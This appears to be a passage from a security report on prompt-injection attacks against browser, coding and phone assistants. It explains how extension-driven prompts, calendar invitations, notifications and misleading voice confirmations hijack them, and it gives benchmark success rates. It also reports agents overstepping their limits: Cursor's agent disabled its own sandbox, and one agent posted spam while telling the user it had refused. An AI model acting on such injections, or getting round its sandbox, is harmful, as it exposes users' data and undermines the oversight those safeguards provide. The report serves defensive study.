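| Gemini in Chrome | The Gemini application inside the panel | Local files, page contents, screenshots; possibly camera and microphone | Chrome 143.0.7499.192 |
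| Comet | A Perplexity test site that the agent trusted | Control of the agent; browsing history, local files, screenshots | Patched, according to Ankura |
| Edge with Copilot | The moment when the agent changes modes | Actions by the agent on the attacker's prompt | Edge 150.0.4078.48 |
| Opera Neon | A variant of the same method | Actions on websites; email summaries sent elsewhere | Patched, according to Ankura |
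| Claude for Chrome | A trusted marketing page that could send prompts to the panel | Prompts delivered to Claude | Patched, according to Ankura |

The companies paid Weizman a total of $20,500 for the five findings, which is good evidence that they considered the problems real. The repairs to Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome are less well documented. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, mentions patches from Google and Microsoft but says only that the other companies paid for the reports.

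Google already knew about the Chrome flaw by September, because Palo Alto Networks had reported it the previous October, according to SecurityWeek. The company's research team, Unit 42, promotes Palo Alto's own browser as protection against such attacks.

Weizman calls the technique "prompt forcing". In his demonstration against Comet, the agent opened the victim's mail, summarised the last five messages and sent the summary to another address. The extension supplied the whole request, so Comet had no hostile email or web page to detect.

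### Does the attacker's head start weaken the finding?

BragJack works only if the victim has already installed a malicious extension. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* notes that an attacker therefore cannot use it remotely against just anyone, whereas ShadowPrompt allowed remote attacks on anyone with Claude's extension. An extension that can change pages is dangerous even without an assistant, since it can read the pages where the user is logged in. Xakep reports that Weizman knew of no real attacks of this kind.

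However, the assistants gave the extension powers beyond its permissions. An ordinary extension cannot turn on the camera or read local files through Gemini's panel. Browser makers expect some extensions to be hostile, so they restrict what extensions can do to each other and to the browser. By their own standard, this was a serious failure. The Chrome flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

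Attackers also have little trouble getting people to install malicious extensions. The Hacker News' *Two Chrome Extensions Caught Stealing ChatGPT and DeepSeek Chats from 900,000 Users* (2026) describes two that imitated AITOPIA's legitimate AI sidebar. They asked users to consent to anonymous analytics, then sent the users' full conversations to the attackers every 30 minutes. Google had given one of them a "Featured" badge in the Chrome Web Store.

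Store review may not catch such extensions. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 fake AI assistants, with more than 260,000 users, that loaded much of their behaviour from the attackers' server, so the attackers could change it after installation without submitting new code. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes a group that published legitimate extensions for seven years and then sent users malicious updates.

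These campaigns mostly collected conversations and information from pages, and none of the reports describes an attacker hijacking a browser agent. The campaigns still show that attackers can get an extension into hundreds of thousands of browsers. According to LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, 99% of business users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. LayerX sells protection against risky extensions, but the figures are plausible.

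The assistant may install the extension itself. Microsoft studied extensions that imitated AITOPIA and similar products, and observed agentic browsers downloading them without the user's explicit approval. An attacker could then meet BragJack's precondition through the assistant they intended to hijack.

An attacker who needs an extension can reach fewer people at once. The effect on someone who has installed one is much the same, and that person will probably not know that their "PDF helper" or "AI sidebar" is hostile.

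### The browsers inside coding assistants

Weizman's next project concerned browsers that many users may not think of as browsers. Coding assistants write and run software for a developer, and several now include a small browser so that the assistant can preview a project or read a page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Forever Security examined five products and compared them with three rules that ordinary browsers follow:

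- A page cannot run commands on the user's computer.
- A local file opened in the browser cannot read the user's other files.
- Only the browser itself writes the text in the address bar.

The makers had loosened these rules so that the assistant could do its work, and each product broke one of them.

| Product | Rule that failed | What happened | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | No commands from a page | A page led the agent to run the attacker's command | Fixed 1 October |
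| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address | A page put a false address above a fake login form | Fixed 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |
| OpenAI's Codex | A local file cannot read others | One file could read the rest of the disk | Not fixed |
| VS Code | A local file cannot read others | One file could read the rest of the disk | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | A local file cannot read others | One file could read the rest of the disk | Apparently fixed |

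Help Net Security lists only Codex and VS Code as still open, which implies that Claude Desktop has been fixed, but it gives no date or version for the fix.

The attack on files starts with a project that looks like a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to follow its setup instructions. The assistant shows a link to a web page stored in the project, and the developer clicks it. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted such a page to its own project folder, but the restriction did not apply to web workers, background scripts that a page can start. Codex had no such restriction.

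On Forever's test machine, the script explored the disk by reading the hidden index files that macOS creates in folders the user has opened. It collected SSH keys (files that let a developer log in to other computers), passwords stored in project settings, and tokens for publishing software, then sent them out without the developer noticing anything after the click.

Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever's reports because developers must first confirm that they trust a project. Weizman told Help Net Security that everyone confirms, since the assistant is unusable in an untrusted project. He advises teams that use Codex or VS Code to list the projects each computer trusts and inspect the web pages stored in them.

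The attack on Cursor did involve persuading the model. A page showed the developer a "Start setup" button and hid a command for the agent. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer only had to press Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Forever's command only opened the calculator, but an attacker's command would have run with all the developer's privileges. The attack depends on which model the developer uses and does not always work.

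In Copilot, a page could report its own address, and the program checked only that the text looked like a web address. Forever's page gave its address as GitHub's login page. The agent's list of tabs showed the false address too, so an agent that checked the list before entering a password would still have been fooled.

Cursor's browser had an earlier weakness that resembles BragJack. Knostic, another security company, built a malicious MCP server, a type of add-on that gives an assistant extra tools. Once a user enabled it and restarted Cursor, Knostic's code ran in every tab of the embedded browser, and Knostic used this to display a fake login page that collected passwords. Unlike VS Code, Cursor did not check whether anything had altered its own features.

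### Why old flaws reach further now

The flaw in Arkose's puzzle was cross-site scripting, which web developers have dealt with for decades. It would once have been minor, because the same-origin policy would have kept the attacker's script on the puzzle's own subdomain, which held little worth stealing. But Claude's extension accepted messages from that subdomain, so the script could reach the user's email.

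A flaw in a simple extension exposes what that extension can do, but a flaw in a browser assistant gives access to whatever the user's accounts contain, because the assistant works inside the user's logged-in sessions. AI Central observes that Comet, Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome, launched in May 2026, all put the agent inside those sessions. It reports more than seven million downloads of Claude's extension.

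Hijacking the agent also saves the attacker work. Malware that stole from webmail and online shops used to need code for each site, and that code could stop working when the site changed its layout. A hijacked agent needs only a sentence or two in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. Xakep notes that security software may struggle to detect the theft because a legitimate part of the browser carries it out.

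Many programs on a developer's computer accept connections only from the same machine, known as localhost. Some require no password because outsiders cannot connect, but an assistant in the browser is already on that machine. Notebookcheck reports that in the Zenity research that included the WhatsApp newsletter, Comet gave the attackers remote control of a computer through Ollama and Open WebUI, two AI programs installed on it. Edge and Gemini in Chrome tried to block access to localhost, but the researchers quickly got around the block. Gemini then deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Edge corrupted a database.

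## What changes when the assistant is built into the operating system?

An assistant in a browser can use the websites where its user is logged in, while one built into an operating system can also use other apps and the hardware. On an Android phone, for example, Gemini can read new notifications aloud, search the user's email and calendar, switch on lights through Google Home, and open a video call in another app.

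System integration changes the attack surface in five ways:

- Notifications bring in text from every app that can show one, and anyone who can message the user can write some of that text.
- Many people speak to the assistant while driving or cooking, so they know what it is doing only from what they hear.
- Device controls extend to physical things such as lights, boilers and windows.
- Some links open an app instead of a web page. A link that starts Zoom makes use of Zoom's permission to use the camera.
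- The assistant may store memories under the user's account, so something it saves on a phone can also affect the user's computer and smart speaker.

### How a calendar invitation opened a window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and through Google Assistant. They used emails, shared documents and, most often, calendar invitations, and needed only the victim's email address. Users can set Google Calendar to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds, so a stranger's success depended on that setting. A colleague or spouse would often get past the stricter settings.

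One attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. Gemini reads the titles, so the attacker's text enters its context.
4. The victim says "thanks", and Gemini opens the windows in the victim's home.

The attack got round a safeguard in Gemini by waiting for the user to say "thanks". Gemini has a main model that plans the work and separate agents for the calendar, smart home and other services. Google allowed only the main model to start an agent, so hostile text that reached the calendar agent could not call the smart-home agent directly. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the attacker's event title, to the main model. The title contained an instruction for that model to act when the user next said something ordinary. Johann Rehberger had earlier published this technique, known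 as delayed tool invocation.

The researchers used the same method to turn on a boiler and delete calendar events. On Android, where Gemini could open other apps, they also started a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. Another attack revealed the titles of six meetings to a website's owner by opening a web address that contained them. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

Two of the paper's 14 scenarios rest on earlier work or inference. For false information planted in Gemini's memory, the paper relies on a demonstration by Rehberger. It describes an email attack that spreads itself to the victim's contacts as something an attacker could build from the data theft.

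Nassi and colleagues rated ten of the scenarios as high, very high or critical risk. They give the share as 73%, which would fit if they counted the Zoom attack twice, since they delivered it by both invitation and email. Each rating combines the worst harm an attack could do with its likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack. For most of the scenarios, the paper's descriptions give

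$$L = \frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

for equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and the user's involvement. Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely.

The researchers then estimated how likely the attacks would be with five defences in place. They assumed an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge and months of work. The average likelihood score fell to 7/6, or about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would have left the worst attacks at high risk rather than medium. The ratings are useful for ranking the attacks by harm, but the estimate of what the defences would achieve is only a judgement.

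### Google's response, and another invitation

Google's reply, which the paper prints in full, lists three main changes. Gemini would ask for explicit approval before risky operations, such as controlling a device or working across apps. It would detect suspicious web addresses better. A program trained to recognise hostile instructions, called a classifier, would filter them out. Google tested the changes by rerunning the researchers' attacks with variations. It called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had carried out most of them on live products.

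In January 2026, the security company Miggo showed again that a calendar invitation could leak private data. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), the invitation told Gemini to summarise the user's meetings on a particular day and write the summary into the description of a new calendar event. The user saw only a harmless reply about a free time slot. TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026) reports that many workplaces let an event's participants read the updated description, so the attacker could read the summary.

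Google had a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed Miggo's instructions because they described the ordinary calendar tasks of summarising meetings and creating events. Google has since added further protections.

### Any app that can raise a notification

*Gemini's Secret Affair*, published by the security company SafeBreach on 3 June 2026, describes a much easier way to reach the assistant. One of the company's researchers, Or Yair, had worked on the calendar attacks. Android gives Gemini a tool for reading notifications, and SafeBreach found that the tool passed on hostile text from incoming messages. The attacker could send this text through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, SMS or any other app that shows a notification on the victim's phone.

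This works without a flaw in the messaging app, as did the newsletter that Atlas spread through WhatsApp Web. Gemini itself carries strangers' text across the trust boundary when it gathers notifications for the owner.

Even without using another tool, the attacker could change what Gemini told the user. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message in which a named colleague asked the user to upload research documents to his Google Drive. The attacker did not need to know anyone's name, because Gemini could attribute the fake message to a real sender from the other notifications.

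Asking the user for approval would not prevent this, since Gemini only reads out a message and the user is the one who acts on it. Someone holding the phone could check the notification itself, but a driver would probably rely on what Gemini read out.

The victim still had to ask Gemini to read the notifications. Nassi and colleagues had warned that some systems don't require this step. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, summarises notifications when messages arrive, so its model processes a stranger's text without a request from the user. The researchers did not demonstrate an attack on Apple Intelligence.

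### How a "yes" came to mean something else

SafeBreach next tried the delayed instructions that had opened the windows in 2025. Gemini refused every time. It did open the windows if the user asked it to, or if the user replied "yes" when Gemini asked whether to open them.

From this, SafeBreach inferred that Google's check probably compared the user's latest words with Gemini's latest output and allowed the action if the two made sense together. "Yes" made sense as an answer to a question about windows, but "thanks" did not. The flaw was that an attacker who had injected text could influence Gemini's output and so supply the question.

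The attacker now had to make Gemini ask a question about windows without the user understanding it. SafeBreach found two ways to do this and also combined them. In the first, Gemini could ask in a language the user did not know, then add a harmless question in English. The user would take the foreign words for a glitch and answer the English question. In the second, Gemini could put the real question in the text of a link, which appeared on the screen but was not read aloud. The user heard only a question such as whether they were still there.

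In both cases, Google's check found a request for permission followed by agreement, although the user had agreed to something else. SafeBreach calls this technique Fake Context Alignment. It restored most of the earlier attacks and added some:

| What Gemini did after the "yes" | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|
| Opened connected windows | Control over something in the home |
| Opened Zoom and joined a meeting | Live video from the phone |
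| Saved a false name for the user | A change that lasted beyond the conversation |
| Scheduled a daily task to read recent messages | Repeated processing of incoming text |

The Zoom attack also had to get past a check on web addresses. Gemini rejected addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service did not class as safe, but it followed a redirect from a safe address to a link that opened Zoom. SafeBreach demonstrated this by making its test phone connect to a local server instead of SafeBreach's real website, which never carried the redirect. An attacker would have needed a website that Google already considered safe.

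The two lasting changes, a saved memory and a repeated task, were new. In the calendar research, delayed instructions had failed to make Gemini create either one, apparently because Google guarded those features more strictly. The repeated task is probably more serious, because the attacker could send new instructions before each day's reading. SafeBreach also points out that Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account, so a message received on a phone could affect the assistant on a tablet or speaker.

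SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped them, more than six months before the report came out. Miggo's attack, published two months after the fix, still got past Google's detection. SafeBreach does not say whether Google also changed how it matches a "yes" to a question.

SafeBreach gives no success rates for the new attacks, so their reliability is unclear. The demonstrations still cast doubt on the researchers' earlier estimate of what an attacker would need, because SafeBreach found the new method by trial and error, using ordinary messages. However, Google may not have used the exact combination of defences that the estimate assumed.

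### Why a spoken confirmation is weaker

An approval request on a screen can name the action and stay visible until the user has read it, but the user must answer a spoken request from memory. A spoken "yes" also does not name the action, so it could answer any question that came just before it.

A voice assistant also keeps more than one version of the conversation. The model writes text, and the phone shows some of it on screen and reads some of it aloud. Google's check apparently relied on what Gemini had written, while the user relied on what they had heard. For a user who is driving, the check would have to compare the "yes" with the words the phone spoke, and those words would have to be in a language the user understands.

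Voice assistants also make it easy for an attacker to get a reply from the user. When Gemini asks a question, it opens the microphone and waits, so an attacker who needs several exchanges can have it keep the conversation going. People are used to small errors in these conversations and may answer "yes" just to continue. They are also less likely to notice a strange result, since they may be nowhere near the windows.

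Nassi and colleagues suggest that an assistant should count down before an operation, report what it has done and offer a way to reverse it. A user can reverse some operations, such as opening a window, but cannot take back video that someone has already watched. The researchers left the countdown out of their estimate of the reduction in risk because it relies on the user to notice the attack.

Confirmation also has to show the details of an action. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 conference talk for developers, distinguishes two effects of an injection. In action poisoning, the attacker changes what the assistant does, for example by making it open a website when the user asked for a summary. In data poisoning, the assistant takes the kind of action the user asked for, but with details the attacker chose. In Apple's example, a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker.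 The user expects to be asked to approve a message, so a prompt that only asks whether to send it would not reveal the change.

### What on-device processing leaves open

Running the model on the phone reduces the data that the company's servers receive, and companies often present it as the private option. But Chung and Badhe argue that local processing determines only where the computation happens. The operating system still controls what it collects for the model, what it keeps, and how it uses the answer. They describe six ways in which privacy can fail even with local processing, using hypothetical examples.

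| Failure surface | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access expansion | An app or assistant indirectly uses information outside its task | An app without access to email gets an answer drawn from email |
| Context assembly and collapse | Information from one part of life affects another | A private message influences a draft to the user's manager |
| Inference amplification | The assistant works out a sensitive fact that no source stated | Calendar entries and a request for leave suggest an illness |
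| Persistence and secondary use | Information stays available after the task | The user deletes a note, but a summary of it remains |
| Actionable disclosure | An action reveals information that did not belong in it | The assistant emails a private comment to a supplier |
| Governance drift | Access, storage or routing changes after a review | An update sends requests to the cloud that used to stay on the phone |

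Prompt injection can cause some of these failures, especially actionable disclosure. Others can happen without an attacker. For example, an assistant can carry out its user's request correctly and still put a medical fact in a work email.

Chung and Badhe also treat summaries and embeddings as private data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so that a computer can search for similar texts. Deleting the original may leave behind its embedding, its summary and any facts the assistant inferred from it. This matters most when other people can use or inspect the device, because storing the data locally does not protect against them. An abusive partner who shares a phone may search the assistant's history, and a journalist may face pressure to hand over a searchable record of their work.

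The paper examines the documentation of four components:

- Apple's Foundation Models, the tools that let apps use its models
- Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need a larger model
- Android's AICore, which runs the small Gemini Nano model on a phone
- Microsoft's Recall, which saves pictures of the user's screen so that they can search them later

Each of the four could score from 0 to 3 on five kinds of control. All four scored 1 for both limiting data and keeping contexts apart, because the documents described broad boundaries rather than limits for each task. Three scored 2 for memory and retention, and Apple's Foundation Models scored 1. None received a score for overseeing tools and cloud requests, because the documents left a relevant question unresolved in each case.

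These scores measure what companies have documented. Chung and Badhe did not test the products, and they warn against ranking the products by score. Both work at Google, but they scored Android's component no higher than Apple's cloud service or Recall on any of the five.

A local model can also follow instructions in malicious text. According to Fox News, RSAC Research reported that its attacks on Apple's on-device model succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* explains that an attacker needed only to send crafted text through the ordinary interface for apps. RSAC says Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, and RSAC knew of no real attacks when it published its findings.

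*Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) shows that an intruder who already has access to a computer can misuse a browser's built-in local model.

### How Apple, Google and Microsoft limit their assistants

The three companies place their main protections at different points. Apple's documents focus on the moment before an app acts, Google's on rules and filters around Gemini, and Microsoft's on the agent's rights.

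| | Siri AI | Gemini | Copilot Actions on Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can use | Messages, email, photos, the screen, and actions that apps offer | Email, calendar, files, notifications, smart-home devices and links to apps | Six folders in the user's profile, plus anything the user adds |
| Main limits | Approval according to risk; unlocking the phone | Approval for sensitive operations; link checks; rules on combining tools | Off by default; a separate account and workspace |
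| Cloud processing | Apple's Private Cloud Compute when the phone's models are not enough | Google's models for the assistant; Gemini Nano on the phone for some app features | Microsoft's agent design addresses rights on the PC |

#### Siri AI

Apple released its rebuilt Siri, called Siri AI, with iOS 27 in September 2026, as a beta that users had to join a waiting list to try. It can find a film that a friend mentioned in a message, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out steps in several apps. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27* (Klosowski, 2026) is a guide for users from the digital rights group EFF.

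Apps offer actions to Siri through App Intents. In Apple's example, a photo app offers an action that deletes a picture. The developer describes the action with one of Apple's standard templates, which sets a level of risk. When Siri's model chooses the action, separate software combines that level with the current state of the phone. If the risk is high, the system asks the user, and the deletion runs only if the user agrees.

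The risk is sometimes hard to judge from the action alone. Setting a kitchen timer appears harmless, but the model may fill in a text label for it. An attacker could use an injection to store instructions in that label, and Siri would read them when the user later asked for a list of timers. Apple therefore considers the situation as well as the action before deciding whether to ask the user for approval. SafeBreach tested only Gemini, so its results are not evidence of how well Siri's approvals would resist a misleading question.

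Siri also answers from the lock screen, so someone who has picked up the phone can try to exploit it. Apple's templates can require the user to unlock the phone before an action runs. Developers can make that requirement stricter but cannot weaken it. According to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, the system triggers both checks based on its assessment of risk.

Siri AI sometimes displayed information from apps protected by a face scan or passcode without asking for either, according to the Russian article *Siri пробила защиту iPhone*. This was an ordinary software error, not prompt injection, and Apple fixed it in the third test version of iOS 27.3, released to developers on 30 November 2026.

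SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* explains that Siri handles as much as it can on the phone and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, which uses hardware-isolated processing. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes extending that service to computers in Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks, including those where the model uses tools. The requests that let the assistant do the most are therefore among those most likely to leave the phone.

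Apple says its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, even when it runs on Google's machines, and that outside researchers will be able to inspect that software. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* objected in June that, until outsiders could inspect the arrangement, users largely had to trust Apple's claims.

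Users can export a report of the requests their iPhone has sent to Private Cloud Compute. This helps them check afterwards, but Chung and Badhe point out that the report does not show that the user received a warning before the data left the phone.

Siri AI appears to have less lasting memory than Gemini. РБК-Україна's *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27*, a Ukrainian article that cites Macworld, reports that Siri AI does not build up a picture of the user from earlier interactions. An attacker therefore probably has no equivalent of the memory that SafeBreach altered in Gemini. However, the Siri app does keep a conversation history and syncs it across the user's devices through iCloud, according to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over*.

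The same Ukrainian article reports that iOS 27 restricts outside models, including ChatGPT, from reading the screen directly. This lets fewer companies see the screen's contents but makes users more dependent on Apple's own assistant. The July 2026 measures on Android tend to have the opposite effect.

#### Gemini

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the defences for Gemini in services such as Gmail and Docs. Fixed rules determine when Gemini must ask for approval, which links it may use, and which tools it may use in sequence. Google keeps these rules in one central system, so when it discovers a new attack, it can change a rule faster than it could retrain a classifier or a model.

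Google turns each known attack into many variations, trains its defences on some of them and tests on others. It says this has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figures. Google, Apple and OpenAI all accept that the problem remains unsolved.

The description covers Google's online services but not Gemini's permissions on Android. AICore separates the requests that apps send to Gemini Nano and, according to its documentation, does not store them. These protections do not control which data an app collects beforehand or what it does with the answer. They also do not stop Gemini from reading a hostile notification, because the assistant does that outside AICore.

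#### Copilot Actions

Microsoft treats an agent more like another person using the computer. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes giving each agent its own standard Windows account, so the system can apply different permissions to the agent and the user. The agent works on a separate desktop, in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, while the user keeps working on theirs. These features work only after a user turns on a setting for experimental features.

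By default, the agent can reach six folders in the user's profile, and it cannot exceed the permissions of the person who enabled it. According to Windows Latest (2025), these limits should keep it out of system files, stored passwords and other apps' data. An attacker who influenced the agent would then have more trouble taking over the computer than if the agent ran with all the user's rights.

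The six-folder limit does less to protect the documents inside those folders. If the user's tax return is there, the agent can read it, and an injected instruction may tell it to send the contents elsewhere. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reports that Microsoft warned that agents could leak data or install malware. In November 2025, Microsoft began offering Copilot Actions to people who test early versions of Windows, according to its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). The following month it added support for agent connectors, which link agents to other apps and tools. Each connector that a user enables lets the agent reach something beyond its six folders.

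## How often do these attacks succeed, and do they happen outside the laboratory?

Most of the attacks described so far are demonstrations, in which someone made an assistant do something harmful, usually with their own accounts, and published the steps. A demonstration proves that a flaw exists but gives little idea of how often the attack would work on other people's assistants.

Benchmarks help estimate how often attacks succeed. Researchers run the same attacks against several models and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. These rates allow comparisons between models, but they depend heavily on who wrote the attacks, and the assistant is usually tested on an imitation of a website. A company testing its own product can include every safeguard its customers get, but it also chooses the attacks and decides which results to publish.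 Google, for example, claimed progress with Gemini without giving figures.

Tests of this sort can't show whether criminals use the attacks, so security teams search real websites for injections planted by strangers. These searches can't show whether any assistant followed the injections.

### Six assistants and a rigged game

LayerX, which found the ClaudeBleed flaw, ran a test in which six assistants all gave away login details. It calls the technique BioShocking, after a video game whose main character accepts a false reality.

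LayerX made a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. A user opened the page and asked the assistant to win the game. After the assistant learned that wrong answers counted as right, the puzzle instructed it to open another address and copy the text there. The address redirected to login details in a private GitHub project where the user was logged in. Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension all copied them, and none treated the theft as a breach of its rules, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

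LayerX attributes this to assistants dropping their safety rules once they take their surroundings for fiction. That may be right, but LayerX reports no test without the puzzle for comparison. The assistants might have copied the text simply because the user had asked them to finish the game and copying it was the next step. The redirect may also have helped the attack, since the puzzle never named GitHub as the place to look.

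LayerX's attack worked on all six products, but this doesn't show a 100% success rate, because LayerX doesn't say how many times it tried each product or how many versions of the page it went through before one worked. The login details were a harmless text file that LayerX had planted. LayerX reported the findings to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, so they were several months old when they appeared in June 2026. LayerX lists the flaw as fixed in Atlas and says that Anthropic's patch for its extension failed.

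LayerX also has a commercial interest, since it began selling protection for agentic browsers in February 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *LayerX Launches Agentic Browser Protection Solution* (2026). The test is still useful because the same page worked on products from six companies, so a mistake by one developer is unlikely to be the cause.

### Success rates in a copied shop

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed independent figures for current browser agents. It uses working copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, so that researchers could attack agents without harming anyone. The browser tests used a copied online shop with about 90,000 products. The agent had 27 tools, which let it open pages, fill in forms and use saved passwords and card details.

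The user always asked for something ordinary, such as which reviewers mentioned fingerprints on a product. The attacker's instructions arrived in one of three ways:

- in the description of a tool, which the model reads to learn how to use it
- in a tool description that sent the agent to the attacker's website, where further instructions waited
- in a customer review on the product's page

An automated attacker wrote the injections and tried each one on an agent running GPT-5.1, studying the failures and rewriting the text for up to ten rounds. The researchers selected attacks that had worked and replayed them unchanged against other models.

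| Framework | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2% | 97.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 77.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3% | 25.0% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.7% | 83.1% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 27.6% | 56.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 55.6% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 88.8% |
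| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 97.2% |

A framework is the software that connects a model to its tools. None of these combinations is a browser that people can install. For instance, the Gemini row describes Gemini 3 Pro in a developer's toolkit, without the extra checks that Google builds into Chrome. The researchers switched off OpenClaw's own browser and web tools so that every agent had the same ones.

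Resisting attacks need not make an agent less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for none of the attacks and completed as many ordinary tasks as Gemini 3 Pro. An agent can also score well on safety because it is bad at everything, so safety scores can be misleading without the task completion figures in the last column. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, completed only a quarter of the ordinary tasks.

Chen and colleagues found that the injected reviews were notably less effective than the attacks through tool descriptions, and that agents that read a hostile review rarely followed its instructions. The figure of 62.2% therefore does not mean that a hostile comment on a web page takes over Gemini in most cases. Changing a tool description is much harder than posting a review, because the attacker has to control or tamper with something the user has installed, such as an add-on.

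The attacker tuned every injection against an OpenAI model, so the zero success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 show only that those injections did not work on it. An attacker who tuned them against Claude might do better. The samples are also small. The published percentages suggest that one of the five attack categories had about eight cases and another about ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 4.5% success rate would then come from one success in each of those two categories.

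Chen and colleagues judged success by checking what had changed in the shop. In one run, an agent posted a casino advertisement as a product review and then told the user that it could not help with spam. A test based only on the agent's final message would have counted this as a refusal.

### When the attacker can try again

*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) tested attackers who could revise an injection after each failure, across 1,024 tasks and seven models. Each attack began with a fixed injection and ran for up to 64 attempts, stopping when a checker confirmed that it had succeeded.

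| Model | Fixed injection | After up to 64 attempts | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change something in the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 FL | 4.0% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
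| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The last two columns split the adapted attacks by the attacker's goal, which was either to make the assistant give the user a false answer or to make it change something in the application.

The fixed injections ranked the models' resistance incorrectly. They succeeded on about five of the 1,024 tasks with GPT-5.5 and about six with Kimi K2. Once the attacker adapted, it succeeded on two thirds of the tasks with GPT-5.5 and nearly all of them with Kimi K2. Fixed injections succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 than against either of those models, but Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven to the adaptive attacks.

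This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that models mostly recognise familiar attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording a refused attack until it is unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found the same pattern with pop-ups on web pages. Attacks on an agent protected by the SnapGuard defence succeeded 15.9% of the time when the pop-ups stayed the same and 80.6% when the researchers adapted them. Across all the protected agents, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

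Attacks can be a real threat even when few attempts succeed. In two public contests that Damianakis and Psounis examined, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. At that average, a contestant would need about 50 submissions for one success, which would take an afternoon. In one of the contests, the attackers also favoured kinds of injection that the standard benchmarks test too rarely.

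In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026), of Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, disputes published success rates of 42% to 98%, pointing out that they tend to come from since-retired models and from the weakest model in each study. None of 140 attempts with his own multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Zero out of 140 still leaves room for a real risk. If an attack works with probability $p$, the chance that it fails 140 times in a row is $(1-p)^{140}$. Saban's upper limit is the value of $p$ at which so long a run of failures would happen only 2.5% of the time:

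$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/140} \approx 2.6\%$$

His results agree with *BrowseSafe++* more than they first seem to. Both found that attacks not tuned against the target almost always fail on recent models. Saban attributes the high published success rates to text that a program optimised through repeated trials, and *BrowseSafe++* shows how much difference repeated trials make. *BrowseSafe++* also weakens his point about retired models, because it tested Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than the models he tested.

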